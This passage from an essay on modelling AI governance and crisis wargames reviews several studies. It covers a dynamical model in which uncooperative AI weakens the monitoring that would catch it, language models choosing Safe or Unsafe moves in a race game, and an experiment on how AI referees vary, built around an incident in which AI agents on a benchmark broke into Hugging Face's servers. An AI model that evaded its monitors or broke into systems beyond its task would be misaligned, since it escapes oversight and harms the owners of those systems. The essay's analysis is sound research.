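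A simulation is more useful when it reports which assumptions would reverse its result. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* divides the AI labour that builds future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Each kind tends to reproduce itself, but cooperative work also produces some uncooperative AI by accident, which is called leakage. With the central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. If leakage is half as large, the share settles just under 10%. It falls by more than half because uncooperative AI also weakens the monitoring that would catch it, so the less of it there is, the easier it is to catch.

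The same result follows if uncooperative AI is about 30% worse at reproducing itself, or if detection and repair are three to six times as effective. A reader who rejects the 25% can therefore see which assumptions to dispute, and can move the sliders in the published version. EleutherAI holds leakage constant, whereas in *AI 2027* it rises sharply and then falls once OpenBrain starts taking care. EleutherAI thinks the truth is somewhere between the two.

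### Different players, same rules

Even with the risk fixed, the software needs something to make the players' choices. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a race in which each company chooses Safe or Unsafe development every round. Safe moves it forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, after which it has a 20% chance of ending each round, and the company in front wins a prize of 100 points. The winner may then lose everything, with a probability equal to a maximum set by the designers (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe. Under the 60% maximum, a winner that chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine has a 40% chance of losing everything.

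In the first five rounds of two-player races, the models' average rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People in an earlier experiment chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Under the 60% maximum, a winner that plays Unsafe at the lowest of these rates has about a 10% chance of a setback, compared with about 50% at the highest rate. Changing the model can therefore change the risk about fivefold under the same rules.

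Part of the difference may come from models not understanding the game. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, recalled the rules of the race 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a round would change the state of play only 22% of the time. Its choices also depended on the story around the rules. It never chose Unsafe at any risk level when the race was about technology, but did so up to about a third of the time under other stories. A simple mathematical model of the same game predicts that players will almost always choose Unsafe at 10% and 60% risk and almost never at 90%. Larger models would presumably understand the game better, but a designer should check that before treating their games as evidence about people.

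### The same moves under a different judge

Epstein's October 2026 experiment is the most careful measurement so far of how much an AI referee contributes to a result. The game was about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the lab, investigators, a regulator and the next generation of agents, acted over six monthly turns. Epstein ran the script three times, with different dice, under each of three standards for what counted as evidence of the agents' intentions, which made nine games of 42 actions each.

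For each action, the script listed the odds of success and the arguments for and against. The rulebook turned the odds into a target for a 20-sided die and added a bonus for the balance of arguments. One action had odds of 60%, which made the target 9. With a bonus of 2, a roll of 10 became 12 and the action succeeded. Epstein gave the same action and the same roll to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could choose the target itself. It set the target at 12 with no bonus, and the action failed.

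Under this free method, replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini changed 17.5% of outcomes. Most of that was variation between runs, which Epstein found even with the same judge. That variation was much smaller when the judge could only adjust the rulebook's number. Changing the judge accounted for only about 3 percentage points, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that. For designers choosing a judge, how much freedom it has probably matters more than which company made it.

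Epstein next examined whether changed rulings affected the exercise's conclusions. One conclusion was that somebody would adopt a condition on the release of future agents. It depended on 190 rulings and held in all nine games on every judge's first run, though it held in only eight when one judge was run again. Another was that the next generation of agents would resume its predecessors' work. It depended on only 15 rulings. It held in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under a panel of four AI judges, and the count changed for every judge that Epstein ran a second time.

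If a crisis game's ending depends on an AI game master freely deciding whether the game's AI was aligned, the same play could lead to different endings. If the game master changed its ruling as often as Epstein's judges changed theirs, about one game in seven would end differently when replayed with identical play. That figure is a guess when applied to alignment, because Epstein's judges ruled on ordinary actions, not on what an AI secretly wanted.

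An AI referee may also give no sign that it is guessing. The members of Epstein's panel could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. The size of their disagreement did not predict which outcomes would change. Players in a game like Contrary Research's might therefore get a confident account of their AI's betrayal from a referee that would have given a different account on a second attempt.

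### What a million runs leave in place

Repetition reduces the part of a result that comes from chance, but it can't remove the effect of the designer's assumption, because every run uses it. If the two teams with *m* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.7 replace their ten sessions with a million simulated ones, their results settle at 41% and 69%. Each is accurate to about a tenth of a point, and they still differ by 28 points. If anything, the assumption is harder to notice, because a reader who would have doubted a result of four bad endings in ten may trust a figure from a million runs. An assumption is also easier to find when it is a starting number on a rule card than when it is a sentence in a prompt, a weight in a score or the judgement of an AI referee.

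The same software can make the assumption easier to see if its designers vary it and publish all the results. With bad endings in 20% of games with an aligned AI, the formula gives:

| Starting odds | Misaligned AI wins 90% of games | Wins 60% | Wins 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 24% | 21% |
| 50% | 55% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 83% | 56% | 29% |

For a reader who thinks misalignment very likely, the bottom row applies. If players' decisions can move a misaligned AI's success from the first column to the third, they cut the risk from 83% to 29%, which makes the exercise very valuable. In the top row, the same change cuts the risk only from 27% to 21%, and a reader who uses that row may reasonably decide the exercise isn't worth the time. Replaying a game with simulated players and referees can help show which column a policy leads to, if they behave enough like people. The obvious way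 to check that is to run sessions with human players and sort them by what the AI really wanted. Neither kind of game can show the reader which row to use, however many are played.
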